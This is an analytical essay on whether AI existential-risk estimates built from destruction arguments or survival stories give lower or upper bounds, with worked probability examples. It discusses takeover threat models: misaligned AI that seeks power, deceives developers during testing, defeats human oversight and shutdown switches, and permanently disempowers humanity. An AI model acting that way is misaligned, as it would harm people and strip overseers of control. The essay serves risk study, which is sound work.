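# Whether estimates of existential risk from AI are upper or lower bounds

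## How a probability of AI catastrophe is built from parts

P(doom) is the informal name for the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or some comparably permanent loss. Nobody can count past cases of such an event, so people usually estimate its probability by breaking the question into smaller ones, judging each, and multiplying. In the older method, an author writes down a set of conditions that together lead to catastrophe (a destruction story) and estimates the chance that all of them come true. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, instead listed ways in which humanity might escape, such as AI progress stalling, and estimated the chance that every one of them fails. Leonard Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, replied that the first method may give too low an estimate because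 it can miss a route to catastrophe, while the second may give too high an estimate because it can miss a way of surviving. He proposed using both, with the first result as a lower bound and the second as an upper bound. In December 2025 Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed "in principle" that their model gives an upper bound, though they doubted that it overshoots by much.

The probabilities here are subjective, meaning that each measures one person's confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes how researchers in epistemology and cognitive science likewise model opinions as probability functions and learning as updates to those functions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith multiplied his confidence in six premises to get about 5%, which he called a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate". A year later,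 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

### What counts as doom

Two people who quote a P(doom) may mean different events. In *My views on "doom"*, Paul Christiano (2023) complained that the question has many versions with different answers, and that people conflate dying with having a bad future. He thought there was a good chance of bad futures without extinction.

Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and count three outcomes as humanity not surviving: extinction; near-extinction, in which the population shrinks drastically over thousands of years; and loss of autonomy, in which AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. They exclude loss of control, where AI systems hold political power over humanity but people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Their definition also omits a future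 in which people live on indefinitely at a very low level of wellbeing, as they acknowledged when another commentator, Kate Vredenburgh, raised it.

Carlsmith's estimate has an earlier cutoff date, a narrower cause and a looser definition of harm. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilization could realistically reach. His figure covers only catastrophes by 2070 that come from misaligned, power-seeking AI, meaning systems whose flawed objectives lead them to gain and keep power over people in ways nobody intended. It excludes catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong humans.

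Dung had published his own destruction story in 2024, in which the event was the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2100, meaning any lasting condition in which humanity cannot determine its own future. That includes extinction, but also a world in which people's position relative to AI is roughly that of chimpanzees relative to people today.

The same future can count as doom under one definition and survival under another. Suppose that AI systems take over world government in 2060, keep it permanently, and otherwise leave people to flourish. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a future like this and class it as survival. It seems to count as doom under Dung's 2024 definition, since humanity no longer decides its own future. For Carlsmith, the answer depends on how much value the future has lost. He put 95% on the claim that permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would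 be an existential catastrophe.

The letter D can stand for existential catastrophe from AI, on whichever author's definition is under discussion. P(doom) is then P(D).

### Multiplying stages that depend on one another

Both methods rely on conditional probability. P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X, is the probability of Y on the supposition that X is true. For any X with a probability above zero,

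P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X).

Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 100 mornings. It rains on 30 of them, and the bus is late on 15 of those. On the 70 dry mornings, the bus is late 7 times. The probability of a late bus given rain is 15/30, or 50%. The probability of both rain and a late bus is 30% × 50% = 15%, which matches the count of 15 mornings out of 100.

Rain and late buses are not independent, but the multiplication doesn't require them to be, because the conditional figure of 50% already accounts for the dependence. Multiplying by the overall rate of late buses, 22%, would have given 30% × 22% = 6.6%, less than half the right answer. The overall rate would work only if rain and late buses were independent, because the conditional and overall rates would then be equal.

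With more stages the same step repeats, and the result is the chain rule:

P(X₁ and X₂ and … and Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × P(X₃ | X₁ and X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁ and … and Xₙ₋₁).

The chain rule holds because each conditional probability is, by definition, a ratio of two probabilities. When the terms are multiplied, every numerator except the last cancels with the next denominator, leaving the probability of the whole conjunction. The order of the stages doesn't change the product, so an estimator can choose whichever order makes the separate judgments easiest. Starting from the late bus, for example, gives 22% × 15/22, which is again 15%.

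Carlsmith tags his fourth premise "| (1)–(3)", meaning that readers should judge it assuming the first three are true. Cappelen and colleagues explain their conditioning with a series of up to four coin tosses, in which each coin has its own bias. Humanity survives if any toss lands heads, and the tossing stops there. It is destroyed only if all four land tails. With fair coins, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

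They also picture their survival stories as four slices of Swiss cheese, and remark that humanity's prospects depend on whether the holes in the slices are independent. The prospects do depend on this, but multiplying the chances of failure is valid without independence, provided that whoever judges the fourth slice supposes that the other three have failed and takes into account what those failures would reveal about the world. This supposition can change the estimate a great deal. Cappelen and colleagues note, for instance, that strategic conflict between AI systems and humanity would make AI harder both to align with human goals and to control, so a failure of alignment is some evidence that oversight will fail too. Suppose that each of four layers, considered alone, has a 50% chance of failing, but failure in one makes failure in the others more likely, so the conditional chances are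 50%, 70%, 80% and 80%. The product is 22.4%, more than three times the 6.25% for independent layers.

### From entailment to bounds

X is sufficient for Y, or entails Y, if Y holds whenever X does. Y is then necessary for X, because X cannot hold without it. For example, being a heart is sufficient for a playing card to be red, and being red is necessary for it to be a heart.

The whole dispute about bounds rests on one consequence of this: if X entails Y, then P(X) ≤ P(Y). A quarter of the pack is hearts and half of it is red. In general Y can come true together with X or without it, and since X never occurs without Y,

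P(Y) = P(X) + P(Y and not X).

The rule holds because the last term cannot be negative. That term equals the gap, and in the card example it corresponds to the diamonds.

Bar-Hillel and Neter (2012) call this the extension rule. They give the conjunction rule as a special case, under which "X and Y" can never be more probable than X alone. They add that Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that people predictably break the conjunction rule in certain circumstances. A reader who thinks a detailed story of AI takeover is more likely than AI takeover of any kind has made this mistake.

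A lower bound on P(D) is a number that P(D) cannot fall below if the stated assumptions hold, and an upper bound is a number that it cannot exceed. A point estimate is a best guess at P(D) itself, and it can be too high or too low. Zero and one are correct bounds on any probability, so a bound can be correct but uninformative. A bound is more informative the closer it is to P(D).

Now let A be the event that every condition in a destruction story is true. If those conditions are jointly sufficient for catastrophe, A entails D, and P(A) ≤ P(D). Let F be the event that all the survival stories on some list fail. If each of those stories would rule out catastrophe by coming true, then catastrophe can happen only where all of them have failed. In that case D entails F, and P(D) ≤ P(F). Put together:

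P(A) ≤ P(D) ≤ P(F).

In an invented example, A has a probability of 5%, and catastrophe by some route outside the story has a further 4%. There is also a 6% chance that every listed survival story fails but humanity survives by a path nobody wrote down. P(D) is then 9% and P(F) is 15%. So 5% is a correct lower bound on P(D) and 15% is a correct upper bound, though both are poor point estimates.

If the list of survival stories covered every future in which humanity survives, the 6% would drop to zero and P(F) would equal P(D). Cappelen and colleagues assumed this in their original calculation, but mentioned that one could relax the assumption by adding an entry for "other survival stories". They and Dung therefore multiply the same four numbers but disagree about how to interpret the product. If each story guarantees survival, the product is an estimate of P(D) when the list is complete and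 an upper bound on P(D) when it isn't.

These probabilities are subjective, so a bound holds only within one person's opinions. Someone who gives 10% to conditions that guarantee catastrophe cannot consistently give 5% to catastrophe, but someone who gives those conditions 1% can. If P(A) comes from one author and P(F) from another, neither bounds the other unless a single person accepts both.

A bound on the probability of doom under one definition may also fail to hold under another. A catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 is also a catastrophe from AI by 2100, on the same notion of catastrophe, so a lower bound on the probability of the narrower event also applies to the wider one. Upper bounds carry over in the opposite direction, from the wider event to the narrower one. Cappelen and colleagues use the same rule when they remark that a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability.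 However, neither Carlsmith's event nor theirs contains the other. His scenarios end with nearly all humans permanently disempowered, but some of those futures might leave people a good deal of private freedom, which Cappelen and colleagues' definition counts as survival. A lower bound on the probability of his event is therefore not necessarily a lower bound on the probability of theirs.

### Bounds and error bars

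Published ranges for P(doom), such as "between 5% and 15%", mostly show how the answer changes when the author changes the inputs. Readers are likely to take such a range for an error bar, like a 95% confidence interval, but it isn't calculated from a sample. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples.

When Carlsmith put low-end and high-end values into his six premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. All of these are values of P(A). Someone who accepted every high-end input would be committed to a P(D) of at least 40%, so the 40% figure is not an upper bound on P(D).

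Cappelen and colleagues give a similar range for a "hesitant pessimist", who thinks that each survival story has a 5% to 25% chance of coming true if the earlier ones have failed. They put the resulting P(doom) between roughly 24% and 81%. The upper figure is right (0.95⁴ is about 81%), but the lower one appears to be a slip, because 0.75⁴ is about 32%, and 24% would need a top chance of 30% per story. With either lower figure, the bottom of the range is the smallest P(F) that the pessimist's judgments allow, not a lower bound on P(D). If the four stories leave out a likely enough way of surviving, P(D) could be 20%, or 10%, without changing any of those judgments.

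The two kinds of uncertainty are also reduced in different ways. More evidence about the listed survival stories can narrow the range for P(F) without changing the gap between P(F) and P(D). Adding an overlooked story closes part of that gap but requires estimating another probability. Even though P(D) ≤ P(F), a bad estimate of P(F) can be lower than P(D). If an estimator puts P(F) at 10% when careful thought would have given 20%, the 10% may well be below P(D), however complete the list is.

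## Arguments for catastrophe as lower bounds

If an argument's premises together entail catastrophe (D), then the probability that they are all true, P(A), is a lower bound on P(D). This holds however improbable the premises are, and however many other routes lead to catastrophe. The other routes only affect the gap between P(A) and P(D).

Dung relied on this in 2024, when he published an argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument is deductively valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are. He invited readers to supply their own probabilities, and wrote that the probability of all the premises being true together "is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion". Lightly reworded, his premises are:

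1. By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by then.
3. If someone builds such AI by 2100, someone will build a misaligned version of it by then, meaning one that doesn't try to do what its designers want.
4. If someone builds misaligned AI with this capability by 2100, some AI of this kind will try to disempower humanity.
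5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

The fifth premise is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI capable of something only if it would succeed whenever it tried. The premise could be false only if someone built the AI before 2100 and it succeeded afterwards. Most of the doubt about whether AI could defeat humanity therefore belongs in the first premise. A reader who gives the first premise a high probability because AI would have a fair chance of winning has misread it, and the product of the premises' probabilities will be too high to be a lower bound.

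The "if … then" wording can cause a similar error. Suppose a reader gives the first premise a 50% chance of being true and thinks that, if it is true, there is a 60% chance that someone builds the AI. The chance that the first premise is true and someone builds the AI is then 30%. But in elementary logic, an "if … then" sentence counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. Read that way, the second premise has an 80% chance of being true, which is the 50% chance that the first premise is false plus the 30% chance just calculated. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives 40% instead of 30%. The correct factor is the conditional probability, 60%. A reader who has only the 50% and the 80% can still get a safe lower bound by subtracting each premise's chance of being false from 100%, which gives 100% − 50% − 20% = 30%.

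Dung called the result only a lower bound mainly because some people might deliberately release AI that tries to disempower humanity, whether as terrorism, for fun, or in the hope of ruling everyone else. An AI that destroys humanity because its designers wanted it to is aligned by his definition, so the catastrophe he was writing about could happen even if his third premise is false.

He also conceded that a nuclear war or some other upheaval might halt technological progress, and suggested that readers with no clear view on this could treat the whole argument as conditional on no such upheaval. The product is then a lower bound on the probability of D given no such upheaval. If that bound is 20%, and the chance of no such upheaval is 90%, the lower bound on P(D) is 18%.

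### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they predict the effects of gaining power over people accurately enough to use those predictions in their plans.

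| Premise, by 2070 | Credence in 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
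| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. His two lowest credences are for the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless the systems successfully deceived their developers. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less damage than humanity losing control of the world.

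By the chain rule, the product is the probability that all six premises are true, given his credences. It is therefore a point estimate of the probability that an existential catastrophe comes about in this way by 2070, and a lower bound on the probability of any wider event that includes it. Different people get different bounds from the same premises. In his Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah filled in his own credences before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then decided that his credence in the fourth premise was too low, and moved to about 4%.

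Removing a premise never lowers the probability that all the remaining ones are true, so if the conclusion still follows without it, the lower bound should be at least as high. Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of his argument that leaves out the incentives premise and merges the last three into one. He multiplies 65%, 35% and 20% to get 4.6%, which he also rounds to 5%. But whenever all six of the original premises are true, these three are true as well, so the shorter version should have given 5.1% or more. The 20% would have to be nearly 23% for the two versions to be consistent. The discrepancy is tiny beside his other uncertainties, but it shows how someone who judges the same event twice can arrive at inconsistent bounds.

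The appendix also states the argument in reverse, giving about a 95% chance of avoiding such scenarios. Since 5% is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, 95% is an upper bound on the probability of avoiding it.

Carlsmith gave no new credences for the six premises when he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, but he had already been thinking about raising one of them. Nate Soares (2021) had argued for a much higher figure in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares thought that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone too. In his reply in late 2021, Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been considering a closer link between the fourth and fifth premises. Doubling the fifth from 40% to 80% would by itself bring the product to 10.3%.

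### What the product leaves out

Carlsmith's 5% leaves out some catastrophes because he chose a narrow question. The question excludes misuse, anything after 2070, and futures in which misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe without seeking power. He said that a later date would raise his numbers.

Other catastrophes fit his question but break one of his premises. Let D* be an existential catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned, power-seeking AI. Then

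P(A) ≤ P(D*) ≤ P(D).

Carlsmith wrote that his estimates "are lower bounds" even for D*, and gave examples of what falls in the first gap, between P(A) and P(D*). People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Someone might unintentionally deploy a system that didn't look attractive to deploy. Systems that don't meet his definition of APS might also seek power. For these cases he would add "a percentage point or two" to the 5%, an adjustment he called "especially unprincipled". The adjustment doesn't cover misuse or later dates, which would add further risk.

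In the discussion under his forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Joe Carlsmith went through the premises one at a time to see whether a catastrophe of this kind could happen if each were false. The last three are true in practically any such catastrophe, and the first is fairly weak, so he thought the exceptions come mainly from the second and third. He didn't think these exceptions made up more than about half of the risk.

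That last judgment can be turned into a number. If s is the share of P(D*) that comes from futures where some premise is false, then

P(D*) = P(A) / (1 − s).

With P(A) at 5%, a share of one half gives 10%, and a share of two thirds gives 15%. Adding one or two points, as Carlsmith did, corresponds to a share of between 17% and 29%. Anyone who accepts his 5% and his ceiling of about a half must also accept that P(D*) is at most about 10%. But the ceiling is an extra judgment about futures outside the argument, and the six premises don't support it.

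Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, gave the six premises credences of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He put the probability of any existential catastrophe through AI, whether or not it fitted the premises, at 35% to 40%. By his estimates, the lower bound was therefore 5 to 10 points below P(D).

### Adding destruction stories together

One way to close the gap is to describe more ways disaster could happen. The Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes two ways of combining the conditions for disaster. In a conjunctive model, disaster requires several conditions to hold together, so it is at most as probable as the least probable of them. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them. A model can also mix the two, for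 example when disaster follows either from C₁ and C₂ together or from C₃ alone.

Carlsmith's six premises describe one way a catastrophe could occur, and he listed others in which some of the premises are false. The product of the premises' probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. The entry gives his argument as an example of a conjunctive model and mistakenly treats all six conditions as necessary for catastrophe, which would make the product equal to the total probability.

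To combine stories, an estimator has to allow for overlap. Suppose that a misalignment story has a probability of 10% and a misuse story 8%, and that each would be enough for catastrophe. In 3% of futures both are true, perhaps because a government uses AI to seize permanent power and then loses control of the AI. The probability that at least one story is true is

10% + 8% − 3% = 15%.

Adding 10% and 8% counts the 3% overlap twice. If these were the only two routes to catastrophe, P(D) would be 15%, so the sum of 18% would be too high to be a lower bound. Other routes might raise P(D) to 20%, which is above 18%, but the two stories don't guarantee that. An estimator who doesn't know how much the stories overlap can safely claim only the larger of the two probabilities, 10%, as a lower bound.

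With three or more stories, subtracting every pairwise overlap from the sum still gives a lower bound, because it removes each future at least as many times as the sum overcounts it. Suppose a third story, perhaps an accumulative one in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses, has a probability of 5% and overlaps each of the others by 2%. The sum is then 23% and the pairwise overlaps total 7%, so the probability that at least one story is true is 16% plus the probability that all three are.

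It is often easier to put the stories in order and count each possible future only under the first story that fits it. The estimator then adds the probability that the first story is true, the probability that the second is true but the first is not, and so on. In the two-story example, this gives 10% + 5% = 15%. The sum needs no correction for overlap, and adding a new story can never lower it.

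A policy change can also shift the figures for several stories at once. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that a measure against one disaster may make another more likely. Restricting access to frontier models might prevent some misuse, but it also concentrates power among those who keep access. If such a restriction cut the probability of the misuse story from 8% to 4% and left the others unchanged, the lower bound would fall. It might not fall if the restriction also made a permanent seizure of power more likely. An estimator who revises one story after a policy change therefore has to recheck the others.

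### When survival is the demanding outcome

Soares's deeper objection was to the structure of Carlsmith's argument, which makes catastrophe depend on six things all happening, so that if any one fails, we survive. Soares thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. He pointed out that someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain about each of several stages will get a low overall probability when they multiply the stages together, whatever the subject, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy. He therefore wanted to see the same method applied to survival.

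In his example, humanity is alive in 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. He gave these conditions illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he said were not his own estimates and which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

If all three conditions really are necessary, survival entails all of them, so P(survival) ≤ 22.5% and P(D) ≥ 77.5%. The absence of any one condition is then a destruction story in itself, and the three stories are joined by "or". Counting each future under the first condition that fails gives

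50% + (50% × 25%) + (50% × 75% × 40%) = 50% + 12.5% + 15% = 77.5%.

So a conjunctive argument about survival can also yield a lower bound on P(D), if its conditions are necessary for survival. If the same three conditions were sufficient but not necessary, humanity would survive in at least 22.5% of futures, and 77.5% would be an upper bound on P(D). P(D) equals 77.5% only if the conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

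The arithmetic also assumes that each figure is conditional on the earlier ones. If 50%, 75% and 60% were separate, unconditional judgments, all three conditions could hold together in as many as 50% of futures, provided they were closely linked. The lower bound on P(D) would then be only 50%, the chance that the least likely condition fails.

Carlsmith replied that the argument depends on whether humanity needs all three conditions, and that the probability that it does "pretty clearly shouldn't be 100%". People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving in futures where at least one condition is missing. Those futures then contribute 77.5% × 80% = 62% to P(D), so the guaranteed lower bound falls from 77.5% to 62%.

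Soares published a longer list of conditions in 2022 and put the chance of ruin above 90%. The list covered the state of the world, technical progress on alignment, and how AI developers run their organisations. He allowed that some conditions could make up for others, since a good enough technical solution might remove the need for good coordination. He mentioned that humanity might also avoid the alignment problem altogether, for instance by learning to emulate human brains on computers first. So the conditions are not strictly necessary, and each of these exceptions lowers the bound. He also acknowledged that the conditions are linked, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others.

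One person can accept both 5% and 77.5% as lower bounds on P(D), but the 5% bound is then correct and nearly useless. About 94% of that person's P(D) must then come from futures in which at least one of Carlsmith's premises is false or which his question excludes. Carlsmith couldn't accept this for power-seeking catastrophes by 2070, because he held that futures with a false premise make up at most about half of the risk. Soares didn't accept it either. He mentioned some extra risk from unintentional deployment and other surprises, but his credences for the premises in Carlsmith's short version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which already multiply to 77%. The two therefore disagreed mostly about how likely the listed premises were, and much less about missing pathways.

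Lifland also thought that Carlsmith's framing of the question made the risk look smaller. He compared the situation to a strategy board game, where a player aims for a position that nearly assures a win. For humanity, that position is a lasting state in which nobody will deploy AI that disempowers people. Asking whether a particular system will take over makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be. If 20 developers each had an independent 2% chance of releasing a system that disempowered humanity, the chance that at least one did so would be about 33%.

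It is plausible that humanity must reach a lasting safe state to survive in the long run, but much less plausible that it must do so to survive until 2070. If the world never becomes safe and the risk of catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 26% over 30 years and 95% over 300. Someone who gives humanity a 40% chance of ever reaching a safe state might therefore treat 60% as a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe over a very long future, but not on the chance of catastrophe by 2070.

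Carlsmith objected that aiming for a nearly optimal future is too broad because it brings in misuse, disasters unrelated to AI, and merely mediocre futures. A mediocre future falls short of the best outcome but is not an existential catastrophe, so the chance of missing the best outcome is not a lower bound on P(D). Lifland answered that a state can be stable enough to avoid catastrophe without being close to optimal, and his proposal requires only that stability.

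### A list that is complete by definition

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, claim to list every pathway to omnicide, which they define as an event that kills all or almost all humans. An omnicide is unintentional if nobody, human or AI, intended to kill. Otherwise, the taxonomy classifies it by whether the intention was that of a state, another institution, an individual, or an AI system. An attack aimed at part of the population counts as intentional even if it kills nearly everyone.

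A scenario may fit more than one of the five categories, so they assign it to the earliest that fits. This is the same ordering rule that lets overlapping destruction stories add up without correction, and under it

P(omnicide) = the sum of the probabilities of the five categories.

They add that preventing all five is "logically necessary" for human survival. Carlsmith's reply doesn't apply to this version of Soares's argument, because nobody can survive an event that kills everyone, whereas people might well survive having less than 20 years to prepare.

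The completeness comes from the definitions, however, and doesn't make the probabilities easier to estimate. Carlsmith's premises give an estimator something to judge, such as how hard it is to build a system that won't seek power. "Unintentional omnicide" isn't broken down in this way, so the estimator has to think of ways it could happen and may miss some.

Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each category with one story and give no probabilities. In their unintentional story, robots gradually take over the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland because machines have no use for food, and most people starve. In the story about institutions, governments are fighting robotics companies. After an attack on one company, another releases a lethal pathogen, having kept the vaccine for its own staff as a bargaining chip. If an estimator put a probability on each of the five stories and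 added them up, the total would again be a lower bound on the probability of omnicide, because it would leave out everything else in each category.

Even a perfect estimate of P(omnicide) could differ from P(D), because omnicide and D are different events. Critch and Tsimerman's definition of omnicide excludes extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, as well as futures in which people survive permanently under AI control. Both exclusions make omnicide less probable than existential catastrophe under many definitions. But the definition also includes killing "almost all" people, which makes omnicide more probable. An event that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, who might rebuild over the following centuries, so the loss might not be permanent. P(omnicide) is therefore a lower bound on P(D) only for someone who thinks recovery is impossible or who first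 subtracts the futures in which it happens.

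## Survival stories as an upper bound

Cappelen and colleagues also start from an argument for catastrophe, but theirs has only two premises. The first is that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, meaning capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. The second is that if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Carlsmith and Dung estimated how likely their premises were to be true, whereas Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways each premise could be false, which gives four survival stories.

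They chose this approach partly because people tend to dismiss stories of destruction as speculative. But any specific account of how humanity survives alongside AI for thousands of years may be just as speculative. Dung agreed that neither side can treat its own view as the default until someone proves it wrong.

### The four stories

In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Perhaps larger language models will never learn to plan well, or developers will run out of human data to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such obstacles may matter for the next few decades but matter less over millennia. They add that AI wouldn't have to surpass human intelligence to be dangerous, because millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy might be enough. The plateau also has to be low enough that terrorists couldn't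 use AI to destroy humanity.

In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful. Many people don't believe that AI is that dangerous, and governments and companies have a lot to gain from building it. Even if they all agreed about the danger, each would be tempted to continue while its rivals stopped. Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident is one of the likelier triggers for a ban, but small accidents probably wouldn't persuade anyone, and accidents large enough to do so are less likely. The ban would then have to last for thousands of years. None of the precedents they cite, such as the end of airships after the Hindenburg disaster, is nearly that old.

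In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI exists but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity. Even AI systems that were indifferent to people would meet this condition, though they might compete with people for resources or resist human control. If these systems left Earth, AI companies would go back to developing ones they could use.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects that conflict doesn't have to end in destruction. Nation-states favour their own citizens and often come into conflict, but that alone is a poor reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Similarly, an AI system might want some power without pursuing it by every possible means. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to these points, but say that they never claimed alignment was extremely unlikely, and that their challenges only have to lower its probability somewhat. They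 also point out that states deter one another because their strength is roughly comparable, and humans may be unable to deter vastly stronger AI systems.

In the oversight story, extremely powerful AI exists and some of it would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. The main difficulty is keeping this up for a long time, because human supervisors and shutdown switches sometimes fail and small risks accumulate. For a 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years, humanity would need a constant annual risk of destruction below about 1 in 28,000. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety techniques to fall behind new capabilities from time to time, even if AI helps improve those techniques. They also expect developers to respond to a safe system by building a more powerful one.

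### From four stories to a number

The stories can overlap. For example, humanity might ban extremely powerful AI without knowing that scientific barriers make it impossible. Conditioning each story on the failure of the earlier ones, as in the series of coin tosses, avoids counting such a future twice.

Let t, c, a and o be the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each judged on the supposition that the earlier stories have failed. The probability that all four fail is then

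P(F) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o).

This is the arithmetic behind the slices of Swiss cheese, since catastrophe has to get through every layer. Cappelen and colleagues worked out the result for five imaginary people:

| Chance of success if earlier stories fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Pessimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
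| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| **All four fail, P(F)** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **65.61%** | **21.6%** | **47.88%** |

The alignment fan's column shows how the conditional figures work. A technical plateau saves humanity in 10% of futures. A ban succeeds in 20% of the remaining 90%, which is 18% of all futures and leaves 72%. Alignment succeeds in half of those, which leaves 36%. Oversight succeeds in 40% of that 36%, so it saves humanity in only 14.4% of all futures, or about one in seven. None of the four succeeds in the remaining 21.6%.

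Changing one input can make a large difference to P(F). If Svarc persuaded the pessimist to raise the alignment figure from 10% to 50% and leave the others alone, P(F) would fall from 65.61% to 36.45%.

In the published paper, the hesitant pessimist's range starts at 24%, but it should start at about 32%. The caption of the paper's table also multiplies the chances that the stories succeed, when it should multiply the chances that they fail. The caption's formula would swap the results for the strong optimist and the pessimist, though the figures in the table are correct. The moderate optimist's result is the same either way, because success and failure are equally likely at every layer.

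Cappelen and colleagues also mistakenly write that the strong optimist's overall chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. The optimist's chance is 99.99% and the pessimist's is 34.39%, a ratio of only about 2.9. It is the pessimist's chance of destruction that is 6,561 times the optimist's, because the pessimist's chance of failure is 9 times as high at each of the four layers, and 9⁴ is 6,561.

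None of these slips affects the method. Cappelen and colleagues conclude from it that people who disagree moderately about each story will disagree enormously about the product, and that the probability of doom is significant, "say at least 5%". To support the second conclusion, they imagine someone who gives the two plateaus together at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, which leaves at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the chance of destruction below 5%, this person must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of success, because 20% × 25% is 5%. Giving each a 50% chance isn't quite enough, because together that makes exactly 75%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks the risk is negligible must be very confident in particular survival stories.

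### Dung's argument

Dung's objection to reading this product as the probability of doom, with each step made explicit, goes as follows:

1. If any listed survival story is true, doom doesn't happen.
2. So doom can happen only if every listed story fails. In other words, D entails F.
3. So P(D) ≤ P(F).
4. The list may leave out some ways of surviving, in which case humanity could survive even though every listed story fails.
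5. So P(F) may be higher than P(D).

Dung didn't argue for the first step, because he defined a survival story as a scenario in which AI doom doesn't occur. He spent most of his commentary on the fourth step. His main example was a multipolar scenario, in which humanity survives because many superhuman AI systems keep one another in check.

He also considered an obvious repair, which is to add a catch-all story defined as every way of surviving that isn't already on the list. The list is then complete by definition. But Dung objected that nobody can estimate the probability of a collection of scenarios without some idea of what is in it. If x is the chance that the catch-all succeeds once the other four stories have failed, the five-story product is

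P(F) × (1 − x).

The original calculation is equivalent to setting x to zero. Since x can't be negative, adding the catch-all never raises the product. For the alignment fan, a catch-all with a 25% chance of success would lower the product from 21.6% to 16.2%. So someone who doesn't know x can still use the four-story product as an upper bound.

Defining the existing stories broadly enough to cover every case doesn't solve the problem either. Dung pointed out that someone could define "oversight" to include rival AI systems holding one another back, but overlook that possibility when estimating the chance of oversight. The list would be logically complete, but the estimate for oversight would be too low and the final product too high.

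### Sufficiency and exhaustiveness

Dung's argument involves two separate conditions. The stories are sufficient if the truth of any one of them rules out D, and the list is exhaustive if every future without D falls under at least one story. Sufficiency gives P(D) ≤ P(F). Exhaustiveness gives the opposite inequality, P(F) ≤ P(D), because if the stories cover every future without D and they all fail (F), then D must happen.

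| | List is exhaustive | List is not exhaustive |
|---|---|---|
| **Every story is sufficient** | P(F) = P(D) | P(F) is an upper bound on P(D) |
| **Some story is not sufficient** | P(F) is a lower bound on P(D) | P(F) could be above or below P(D) |

To get from P(F) to P(D), an estimator has to subtract the futures in which every story fails but D doesn't happen, and add the futures in which some story is true but D happens anyway:

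P(D) = P(F) − P(F and not D) + P(D and not F).

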